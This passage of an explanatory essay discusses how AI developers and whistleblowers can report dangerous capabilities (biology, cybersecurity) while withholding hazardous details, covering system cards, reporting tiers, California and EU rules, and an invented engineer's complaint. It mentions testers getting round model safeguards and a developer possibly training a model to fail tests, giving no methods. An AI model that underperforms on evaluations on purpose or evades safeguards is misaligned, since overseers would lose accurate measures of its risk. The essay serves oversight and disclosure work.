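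On this evidence, Gidney was probably right about the circuits, which were close to published work and useless without a machine that nobody had. A proof is more promising for a flaw that somebody can repair within weeks. It could convince a sceptical manufacturer that the flaw is real without revealing the method to everyone who sees the announcement. Trail of Bits argues that even then a proof cannot replace eventual disclosure, and recommends publishing the details about 30 days after a repair becomes available.

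### Which AI capability claims a program can check

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a claim that a program can check. Google could use one because a computer can calculate the correct result of a point addition and compare it with the circuit's output. Some claims about dangerous AI capabilities can also be checked by a program, but many cannot.

| Claim | Can a program check it? | What the proof would leave open |
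|---|---|---|
| A piece of software has a flaw that makes it crash | Yes, by running the software | How serious the flaw is, and whether an AI model found it |
| A code is easier to break than experts thought | Yes, if the attack is cheap enough to run or a computer can check a formal proof of it | Whether anyone could use the attack in practice |
| A model scores 80 per cent on a secret multiple-choice test | In principle, by running the model and marking its answers | Whether the questions measure a dangerous ability |
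| A model's advice about a weapon is correct | Usually not, because an expert has to judge it | Whether the advice would work |
| A model helps beginners with laboratory biology | No, because the evidence is what people did in a room | Whether the trial happened as reported |

Proving a result without showing the method works best for software flaws. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for errors in how programs handle memory, partly because standard tools can confirm them. When an earlier Anthropic model reported 112 such bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them were real. Rating a bug's severity takes more judgement, though human reviewers gave exactly the same rating as the newer model in 89 per cent of 198 reports.

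Proving that a flaw exists does not prove that an AI model can find such flaws, because a company could have bought the flaw from a human expert or given the model a large hint. To rule this out, the program would have to check the model's whole run, starting from a committed copy of the model and its instructions. Proving every step of a calculation takes a lot of computation, and a large model performs an enormous number of steps, so for now it is probably more practical to have an outside tester watch the run.

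Codes are a harder case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published these attacks openly because they did not affect systems in use. If an attack is kept secret, a program could confirm that it recovers a hidden key, provided that it takes little enough computation to run. The proof would normally have to name the code, which may be what the author wants to hide, as in the announcements of December 2026. Cryptographers can prove that at least one code on a list is weak without revealing which, but attackers could still use a short list to decide where to look.

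Biological uplift does not meet the condition. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a program could confirm the arithmetic behind the success rates, but not that the successful participants did the work without help or that the staff recorded the results honestly. If the staff signed their records electronically, a proof could show that the published percentages follow from those records, but readers would still have to trust the staff who signed them.

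Having another AI model grade a dangerous answer would not help much either. A proof could establish that the grader gave the answer nine out of ten, but the grader might be wrong about biology, or its developer might have trained it to be generous.

A hash commitment can still be useful in such cases. Before a trial starts, the researchers can publish a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the full plan, including the parts too sensitive to print, and afterwards a hash of the complete results. A government inspector who later reads both files can confirm that nobody changed the target after seeing the data or removed an inconvenient participant from the records after committing to them. The public would have to trust the inspector about the biology, but not about whether the files were original.

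## What AI capability reports publish and what they hold back

When a company releases a powerful AI model, it usually publishes a *system card*, or model report, which describes the tests it ran and how dangerous it thinks the model is. Outsiders can rarely repeat these tests, because some use secret questions and others use a version of the model without safeguards. Regulators, customers and researchers therefore depend on what the company chooses to publish.

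Companies publish alarming conclusions about their own models. The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) says the model is OpenAI's first to reach the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. Readers still need evidence of how the testers reached that judgement.

### The parts of an evaluation

A typical evaluation tests whether a model could give a beginner expert advice on laboratory work. The testers describe a threat, write questions, try to get the model's best answers, grade them, compare the scores with people's, and interpret the results. The table applies the belief test and the misuse test to each part of their report.

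| Part | What it adds to belief | What it could add to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat considered | Readers can tell whether the test is relevant | Little in general terms, but a complete scenario resembles a plan |
| Test items | Readers see what the test measures and how hard it is | A question can point to a hazardous agent or step, and its answer can supply the solution |
| Method of drawing out the best performance | Readers can tell whether a low score reflects the model or lazy testing | A good deal, if it includes ways round the safeguards |
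| Scoring | Readers can tell whether the marking was strict | Almost nothing in outline, but a full marking scheme resembles an answer key |
| Human comparison | The score acquires a meaning | Almost nothing |
| Results | Readers learn the size of the danger and how certain it is | Misusers learn which model and which subject are worth trying |
| Judgement drawn | Readers can connect the results with the company's decisions | Little beyond the existence claim |

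A company can safely describe the threat in general terms. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, whose main obstacle is difficult laboratory technique. This is enough detail for a reader to object that a real group might have more money or a trained member. A complete scenario would list every step of an attack and identify the hardest ones, which would also be useful to someone planning an attack.

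Developers can safely describe how they score a test, and leaving their choice of method unexplained can badly mislead readers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examine how OpenAI tested its o3 model on troubleshooting in virology. The model had to pick one correct answer from a list, and it scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required both models to identify every correct answer, which is harder. o3 then scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, so the easier version had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published after o3's system card, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might no longer detect improvement.

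A score also means little without a human comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

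The hardest part to handle is *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, since better prompts, more computing time or extra software can raise it. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model's average score rises from 47.3 to 63.7 per cent when the testers give it more software and computing resources and keep the best of five answers. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would want to know these methods too. But a company can report how hard its testers tried without describing their methods. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary team that spent 240 working hours on 89 ways of getting round a model's safeguards, none of which the report describes.

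The judgement is more convincing if the company said beforehand which result would have changed it, and publishing that threshold does not help an attacker. Some tests are so easy that failing them nearly rules out the dangerous ability. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a company that tells an outside body in advance that a score below the science undergraduate average of 60 per cent would rule out expert-level troubleshooting, while a higher score would call for more tests.

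### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, which proposes who should receive each kind of information from a biological safety evaluation. The proposal is based on a precautionary rule that information should go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information or attention hazard.

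| Tier and audience | What the audience receives |
|---|---|
| Tier 1: the public | The research question, the field of biology, the general method, the participants' background, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations, plus full methods and results for tests that are already public |
| Tier 2: trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers | Complete threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and a general account of how the testers enhanced the model |
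| Tier 3: those responsible for guarding against the danger, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to train it for biology tests, and private test sets |

Material can move to a tier that more people may see once the developer has repaired the weakness, or after a fixed period such as 12 months. Many contributing experts wanted developers to publish information about elicitation, but too few agreed for the Frontier Model Forum to put it in Tier 1. As a compromise, a developer might publish the number of hours its testers spent, or a general principle such as letting the model use software tools.

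For about half of the items, the right tier can depend on the result. The Forum recommends, for instance, publishing an example task unless the task itself is hazardous, and naming the model unless the test found a weakness that could greatly increase the risk. Its advice on naming models is not quite consistent. In one place it favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help reduce the danger, but in another it says that the name of a model with such a weakness should not be published.

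If a company waits until it knows a test's result to decide whether to publish an example task, the decision can also reveal the result. Suppose a company runs 100 evaluations, ten of which find a serious weakness, and it omits the example task from only those ten reports. A missing example then reveals a serious weakness. If the company also omits the example from 30 of the other 90 reports, only one in four missing examples indicates a weakness. If it chooses which examples to omit before running the tests, the omissions reveal nothing about the results.

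The tiers also tend to give the public the most evidence when the news is good. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details carry less risk. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. Withholding the details makes sense under the misuse test. But a government that wants to act on the warning will need the Tier 2 information, and the Forum lets developers decide whom they trust with it.

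The Forum called these tiers preliminary and promised regular updates. Its list of *Publications*, which runs to July 2026, shows no later version.

### How STREAM handles sensitive details

STREAM is a checklist for public reports that McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison and the interpretation. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only the stated minimum and zero otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so a company gets no credit for human scores that readers have to look up in another paper.

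STREAM grades only the reporting, so a high mark does not mean that the model is safe or even that the tests were good. A company could score full marks by describing a useless test perfectly, though readers could then see that the test was useless.

One way STREAM lets a company withhold sensitive material is to black out parts of a test item while leaving enough for readers to see what kind of task it is. In a mock question about altering a pathogen, McCaslin and colleagues black out the organism, the change and every step of the answer. A reader can still see that the task demands a detailed procedure, that one part of the answer ran to about 600 words, and that 46 per cent of the test's questions were harder. Those facts help an expert judge the test but would be of little use in a laboratory.

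If even a redacted version would reveal too much, the company can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The report then loses no marks for the omission. For example, if a company withholds its elicitation methods, the independent body can review them and confirm that the testers followed good practice.

This second route also eases a conflict between STREAM and the Forum's tiers. For full marks on elicitation, STREAM requires a description of any data used to give the model extra training for the test. The Forum puts the specifics of such data in Tier 3, which may not be shared even with trusted networks. A developer can satisfy both by letting a government institute inspect the data and vouch for the testing. But STREAM lets the developer choose the outside body, so it could pick a lenient one.

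### The marks of three system cards

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available. They graded each chemical or biological test separately. Not every criterion applied to every test, so the totals differ.

| System card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
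| OpenAI's o3 | Long questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for its virology score but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A card that combined the best practice of all three companies would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted. Since at least one company had already published each kind of detail without apparent harm, the others could probably have done the same.

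None of the cards met the remaining seven. Among other things, they lacked example questions, full accounts of elicitation, and any statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

These marks involve judgement, and all three graders had helped to write STREAM. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before settling the marks. The companies also wrote the cards before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the marks should not be taken to describe the cards of late 2026.

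### Why test questions stay private

The most obvious reason to keep a test question secret is that it may be hazardous. A question written by a specialist can show which problem in a dangerous project is worth solving, and the reference answer may contain the solution. Outside testers are careful about this too. SecureBio's report on a model it tested before release describes the questions only as ranging from general biology to practical troubleshooting of agents that could become weapons. The report does give the format of the tests and SecureBio's conclusion that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

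Developers would have reason to withhold even harmless test questions, because a model may learn the answers in training. AI companies train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can easily include a published test. Suppose a model could answer half of a test's 100 questions through its own ability. If it has memorised the answers to 30 of them from its training data, it will get those 30 right and half of the other 70, for a score of 65 per cent. If human experts average 60 per cent, the testers will wrongly conclude that the model outperforms the experts. A developer that has the questions could also train its model to fail them, which would lower the score without removing the dangerous ability.

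However, as in the botulinum case, secrecy makes errors harder to find. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on several public biology tests levelled off well below 100 per cent, which suggests that some of the questions or answers were wrong. Outsiders cannot look for such errors in a private test.

Capability reports may tell readers little about the tests they describe. According to Reed and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps towards making one, but did not show whether the model had to recall facts, plan a project or follow vague instructions. Publishing the number of questions was useful because readers can use it to estimate how uncertain the score is. If a model can answer half of all such questions, luck alone could easily put its score on a set of 33 anywhere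 from about 33 to 67 per cent.

Printing one of the 33 questions, with the sensitive parts blacked out, would have answered much of this. If a later model memorised that question, its score could rise by at most 3 percentage points, and Anthropic could prevent even that by dropping the question from the score. The risk of contaminating the test is therefore a poor reason to withhold every example, though it is a good reason not to publish a whole set of questions.

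### The biology results for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The ability measured in the system card is therefore present, behind safeguards, in a product anyone can use.

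*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, quotes the results of an exercise in which people used Mythos on difficult scientific tasks and graders marked their reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths (a group of metals). The table sorts the quoted results.

| Published | Summarised | Withheld or left unstated |
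|---|---|---|
| No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The model's errors of judgement, such as citing barely relevant papers and overrating small changes to existing work | The participants' reports, which the quoted results describe only by their marks |
| Graders thought reproducing the work without Mythos would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5 | "Significant operational issues" with the software around the model | The result that would have put the model over Anthropic's next biology threshold |
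| 13 of 16 people in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought the task impossible within 16 hours without Mythos | The model's strength in reviewing literature and analysing data | |

The published figures give a reasonable idea of the size of the effect. The graders estimated that the model saved nearly twice as much work as an earlier one, but even the best plan seemed unlikely to succeed. But both the saving and the participants' verdicts are opinions. Nobody in the quoted results attempted the tasks without the model for comparison, whereas half the novices did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

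The summary of the model's errors passes both tests. It explains why the feasibility marks were low, and a misuser who reads that the model exaggerates the novelty of its ideas still has to work out which ideas are bad. The participants' reports are harder to judge. Outside experts could use them to check the graders. A virus that infects only bacteria is not a weapon, but a good plan for one might reveal methods that apply to other viruses. Anthropic could show the reports to a government institute and publish the institute's opinion of the marks.

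Leaving out the threshold can't be justified the same way, because publishing it would teach a misuser nothing about biology. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but wanted to know what higher number would have counted. Anthropic may not have had one. Mowshowitz thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but they recommend publishing in advance at least a rough set of results that would raise the risk level.

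Companies can often be more specific about cybersecurity. In the system card for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named several of its tests, including ExploitBench and one based on version 147 of the Firefox browser. Naming an old version of a browser probably gives away little, because its makers can fix the flaws in a new version.

### What California and the European Union let companies remove

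Two sets of rules now govern parts of these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

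| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results | A summary of the company's model report, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Grounds for removing something | Protecting trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or complying with other laws | Keeping safety and security measures effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
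| Whether the company must explain the removal | Yes, it must describe the character of the removal and the reason, as far as that reason allows | The Code sets no such duty for the public summary |
| What happens to the original | The developer must keep the removed information for five years | The EU's AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires |

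Under California's rule, an ordinary reader can see that something is missing and roughly why. The European rule makes it easier to check whether the company was right to remove it, because an official already has the full text. California does not automatically receive the unredacted version, but the company must keep it, so an investigator may be able to find it later. A law that combined the two would require companies to show and explain redactions in the public version and give a regulator the full copy.

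Keeping the original also matters because system cards change after release. OpenAI lists dated changes at the top of the card for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, for example, it noted updating some of its alignment tests and adding the model's results on the new versions.

Both sets of rules ask for summaries, which weakens them because a company can leave a fact out of a summary without redacting anything. California's duty to explain applies only to redactions. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a summary that left out the one alarming result might break the law. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a regulator who has seen only the summary may not know there is anything to investigate.

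A report can also disclose that it has withheld something without indicating the subject. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of the company's models.

### Safety as a pretext

A company that withholds information citing safety may be hiding weak evidence or a commercial secret. The botulinum case raised a similar suspicion about a single scientist, and AI companies have far more money at stake. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies sometimes hide dangers, but they don't show that any AI company has.

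Safety cannot explain much of what companies left out of their 2025 system cards. They omitted example questions and elicitation methods, which can be hazardous, but also human scores, margins of error and which results would have changed their conclusions, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. Haste and neglect are at least as likely as concealment to explain these harmless omissions, since companies often run the tests on tight commercial schedules and one company would leave out what another had printed.

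An empty section can also mean that nobody ran the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies, notes that Anthropic concentrated on biological risks and did not run or commission tests for chemical ones. A reader who found no chemical results might have suspected a redaction. A system card can prevent this confusion with one sentence stating that the test was not run.

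Commercial secrecy is one reason companies withhold information, and they admit it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) redacts some text because it would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and some because it would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The Frontier Model Forum cites both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping training data private. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers may withhold elicitation methods for either reason. Since California and the EU both accept commercial grounds for redaction, a company has no legal need to claim a safety reason for withholding a trade secret. It could mark each removed passage with the ground that applies, so that readers could discount the commercial redactions.

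The developers' best reply is that outsiders have read material withheld from the public. Anthropic gave all the redacted text in the pilot report to an internal review team and to METR, the outside evaluator, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The following year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to indicate where its conclusions rested on evidence readers could not see.

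This is a good answer to the charge that redactions hide weak evidence, at least for the passages METR read. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the company left something out of the draft, because an outside reviewer can judge a redacted paragraph but may never learn of an omitted result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's next report, Mowshowitz was impressed by how much alarming information Anthropic had volunteered in August 2026, but only on the presumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

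Anthropic used one of its own models to check for such omissions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the August draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing its maker's assessment of Claude. Searching internal records is the right kind of check because it can find results that never reached the draft. An outside reviewer with the same access and more time would be more convincing.

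The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change went against the company's own interest, and a company that used safety only as a pretext would have had little reason to make it.

Whether a refusal to disclose is a pretext usually depends on the fact withheld. In 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions that, in his view, the company had not fully answered. One was which models, period and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether it could now say that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Another was what prompts the testers had given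 the models. The prompts might show someone how to provoke the same behaviour again, so Anthropic could reasonably have offered them to Casar in confidence. It could have published the dates and model names without helping anyone cause harm.

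## A worked example of an employee reporting a dangerous AI capability

On 12 August 2019, someone who worked in US intelligence wrote a complaint about a phone call between the president and a foreign leader. The complaint consisted of a seven-page unclassified letter and a two-page classified appendix. An employee of an AI company could divide a report on a dangerous capability in much the same way.

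### The letter and its appendix

The writer addressed the letter to the chairmen of the two congressional intelligence committees, began with the allegation, and then explained its basis. The writer had not heard the call, but several officials had given consistent accounts of it. The writer put anything they knew or had reason to believe was classified in the appendix, along with two matters whose status was uncertain. Notes in the letter marked the passages that the appendix expanded on. The writer also asked that anyone who later classified part of the letter explain why and identify the exact information.

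Both parts went first to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), who had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible. On the last day, he told the acting Director of National Intelligence that a preliminary review had confirmed that the writer had authorised access to the information and was expert in much of the subject (ICIG, 2019). The review had also found other information that supported the allegation. The inspector general saw some signs of political bias in the writer, but they did not change his conclusion that the complaint appeared credible.

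The inspector general reached his decision without the official record of the call, because he thought he didn't need it and expected negotiations over access to outlast the deadline. Along with his decision, he sent the White House a request for the records and a notice to preserve them. The letter's writer had not needed to copy anything, because the letter identified the originals to request.

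The complaint then met a legal obstacle unrelated to its quality. The director had seven days to forward a complaint of this kind to Congress, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2019), in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, concluded that the law did not cover this one because the alleged misconduct was not part of an intelligence activity. Tri States Public Radio (2019) published the letter on 26 September, after the House intelligence committee released it with the appendix. A writer should therefore choose a recipient with authority over the subject and expect that someone may eventually publish even the sealed part.

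### The invented case and its recipient

Suppose an engineer in California works on safety tests for an AI company and believes that one of its unreleased models gives beginners serious help with a dangerous biological task. In a trial in March, 26 of 40 attempts with the model succeeded, compared with 10 of 40 without it. The managers who will decide whether to release the model saw these figures on 3 April. On 15 April the company published a preview of its safety assessment, in which it said that the model gave beginners "no significant help". The managers will decide on 1 June.

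The setting is realistic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Speaking up can also be expensive. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In August 2026 Congress was still considering bills to protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

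California's SB 53 gives such an employee some protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report a suspected violation of the Act to the authorities, including a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If the danger involves no violation of the law, the Act protects only staff responsible for addressing critical safety incidents, and only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law.

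The engineer should therefore send the report to the Attorney General and give the company's statement as much prominence as the danger. The accusation about the statement is also safer to document, because the engineer can compare what managers saw on 3 April with what the company published on 15 April without including any biology. That accusation may still fail under the Act's good-faith exemption.

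The first part of the report is "open", meaning it would do no harm if it became public, but the engineer need not publish it. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) regard legal protection for public disclosures as unprecedented in the United States. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, so the engineer cannot know who will eventually read the report.

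### The open statement

The open statement gives the claim, its severity and the decision it bears on. A draft might read as follows.

> An unreleased model at [company] gives people without laboratory training serious help with a task relevant to biological weapons. In a company trial in March, people who used the model succeeded at the task more than twice as often as people who did not use it. The task is one part of a larger project, and the trial does not show that a beginner could complete the rest. On 15 April, 12 days after managers saw the results, the company said publicly that the model gave beginners "no significant help". The company will decide on 1 June whether to release the model. The Attorney General should obtain the trial records before then and ask an independent expert whether the statement was accurate. The writer worked on the trial and saw the results, but does not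 know who wrote the statement or why.

The third sentence states a limit that weakens the claim, but if the engineer left it out and an official later learned of it from the company, the official would trust the rest of the report less. The last sentence separates what the engineer saw from what they might suspect, as the writer did in 2019. This distinction also helps legally, because the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe the accusation, even if it turns out to be wrong.

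The release date of 1 June matters because investigators can be slow. Ganz and Koch note that a European directive gives authorities three months to send a whistleblower substantive feedback. An official who did not know the release date could meet that deadline and still answer after the release.

### The evidence summary

The next layer describes the trial's design and results in enough detail for a statistician to judge them.

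> Eighty people without laboratory training each made one attempt, using harmless materials. The company chose 40 at random to use the model, and all 80 could use the internet. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards. Of the 40 people with the model, 26 succeeded (65 per cent), compared with 10 of the 40 without it (25 per cent). The graders did not know who had used the model.

The gap is 40 percentage points, and by a standard approximation the true effect probably lies between 20 and 60. If the model made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials.

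This calculation assumes that a different person made each attempt. If eight people in each group had instead made five attempts apiece, the attempts would not be independent, because somebody who succeeds once will probably succeed again. With a correlation of 0.5 between one person's attempts, 40 attempts carry about as much information as 13 independent ones (40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)), and the plausible range widens to between 5 and 75 points. The engineer should therefore report the number of people as well as the number of attempts.

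The comparison group's internet access also matters legally, because SB 53 does not count a risk from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. Since that group could search the internet, the gap between the groups is evidence of what the model added beyond internet search.

An official who knows the published research may be sceptical, because novices with AI did no better than those without it in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The engineer can reply in one sentence that the model is newer than those in the trial and that the trial covered a single task instead of a sequence of three, two facts that would not help anyone do the task.

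### An index instead of copies

The engineer could prove much of this by attaching the files, but that would be dangerous and perhaps illegal. Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence* warns that taking files can amount to intellectual property theft. In the same handbook's *Note Taking and Record Keeping*, the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman recalls a client who got into trouble by downloading an entire database, and recommends using "a scalpel, not a hatchet". In this case, the files also include transcripts in which a model explains a dangerous task, and a copy on a home laptop would be easier to steal than the original.

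The same handbook quotes a better method from a guide for corporate whistleblowers. An employee who cannot lawfully disclose records can list them, so investigators know what to subpoena. The US financial regulator, the SEC, also asks on its tip form for the "availability and location" of supporting material that the complainant does not have. The engineer's list might look like this.

| No. | Record | Date | Who holds it | What it would establish |
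|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial plan | 23 February | Head of evaluations | What the company had agreed to count as success |
| 2 | Logs of test runs 1 to 80 | 2–20 March | Administrator of the evaluation database | What each participant and the model did |
| 3 | Graders' marks | 27 March | Outside testing contractor | 26 successes with the model and 10 without it |
| 4 | Slides for the release committee | 3 April | Committee secretary | What managers knew |
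| 5 | Published safety preview | 15 April | Company website | What the company told the public |

An investigator can check most of the accusation with records 3, 4 and 5, which the company can hand over with the task's name blacked out. Only someone who doubts the marks needs to open the logs, which contain the hazardous answers.

The engineer should list files in the index by number and plain description, because a file's title can name the organism or procedure. Job titles are enough to identify the record-holders at this stage, and they keep colleagues' names out of a complaint they may know nothing about. Although the index contains no biology, it should go only to the investigator, because an intruder in the company's network could use it to find the logs.

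### When to write a sealed annex

The engineer should not write a sealed annex of enabling details as a precaution, because any copy could be stolen and the investigator may never need it. Writing one becomes reasonable when an investigator cannot get the originals in time, or when the dispute is about the content of a dangerous answer and no qualified person can read it at the company.

Before writing anything, the engineer should ask who at the recipient's office can store and read the hazardous details. If the office can't name anyone, it isn't ready to receive an annex containing them. If an annex is necessary, the engineer should keep it short, give a reason for including each item, and deliver a single copy to a named person.

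In 2019 the intelligence employee put uncertain items in the appendix, and an engineer who is unsure about a sentence can follow the same rule. But the employee could also consult official rules on what was classified. No such rules cover most facts about a company's model, so the engineer has to apply the belief test and the misuse test to each sentence.

### Sorting the sentences

The sentences below come from an imaginary first draft. Square brackets replace details that the engineer wrote out in full. "Move" means taking a sentence out of the open layers and giving it only to somebody who needs it.

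| Sentence in the first draft | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "An unreleased model gives people without laboratory training serious help with a task relevant to biological weapons." | Keep | There is no finding without it, and newspapers already discuss this kind of danger. |
| "With the model 26 of 40 people succeeded, and without it 10 of 40 did." | Keep | It shows the size of the effect and contains no method. |
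| "Managers saw the results 12 days before the company published its statement." | Keep | It supports the accusation and would not help anyone in a laboratory. |
| "The task was [procedure] with [organism]." | Generalise to "a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons" | An official can open an inquiry without the names, while a misuser would learn where AI now makes up for missing skill. |
| "The model helped most at [step], where beginners usually fail." | Generalise to "The model did more than look up facts" | The kind of help affects how serious the finding is, but the exact step shows a misuser which obstacle has become easier. |
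| "In earlier tests, staff got round the safeguards by [method]." | Move to the company's security staff, and list the test report in the index | An official needs to know that the safeguards failed, and only the people repairing them need to know how. |
| "The transcripts are in [folder], which the head of evaluations controls." | Move to the index | An investigator can use it, other honest readers cannot, and a thief could. |
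| "The company has already added its biology filter to Models A, B and C." | Move to the company's security staff and the investigator | It reveals which model has no filter. |

The last sentence helps a misuser identify Model D, though it looks harmless and an engineer might include it out of fairness to the company. The company's website also lists a Model D, so anyone who compares the two lists can see which model to try. They can try it the same afternoon because it is already on sale. The unreleased model may be more capable, but a misuser cannot use it yet.

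Rewording doesn't help much, because "The company has added the filter to most of its models" still reveals that at least one lacks it, and a misuser could test all four models on sale in an hour. The open report can omit the subject, which has no bearing on whether the company misdescribed its new model. The company's security staff should hear about Model D immediately, since they may be able to add the filter within hours. The engineer can report it as an ordinary fault, without mentioning the complaint.

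Because harmless statements can add up in this way, somebody should read the finished open layers alongside the company's website, earlier system cards and any staff interviews. The engineer's lawyer could do this, and is more likely than the engineer to notice what an outsider could infer.

### If the company denies the claim

If the company says that no such trial took place, or that the engineer misread it, the open statement is one person's word against the company's. The evidence summary helps a little, because its details would be risky to invent, but it cannot prove that the trial happened. The smallest additional disclosure is the index, which an official with the power to demand records 3 and 4 can use to settle the matter without learning any biology.

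A denial may also be true in a narrow sense. Suppose the company tested ten tasks, and the model raised the score by 40 percentage points on one and made no difference on the other nine. The average gain is then 40 / 10, or 4 percentage points, which the company might honestly call insignificant. The engineer can respond by including the scores for all ten tasks in the report, labelled A to J. An official could then see that the average conceals one very large effect. An expert would have to learn that task's name from the trial plan to judge whether it matters more than the others.

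The company might instead reply that its statement described the model with safeguards on. If the preview did not mention this condition, the engineer can already say so in the open layer. The official would still need to know how well the safeguards work, and the index can identify the test report on attempts to bypass them. The official needs the success rate from that report and can leave the methods with the company.

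### If the recipient has no expertise

An official in the Attorney General's office may not know whether a rise from 25 to 65 per cent is alarming, which is a weakness of the present system. LawAI argues that the Attorney General and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI incidents, both need access to specialists. Ganz and Koch want the same for every agency that receives such reports.

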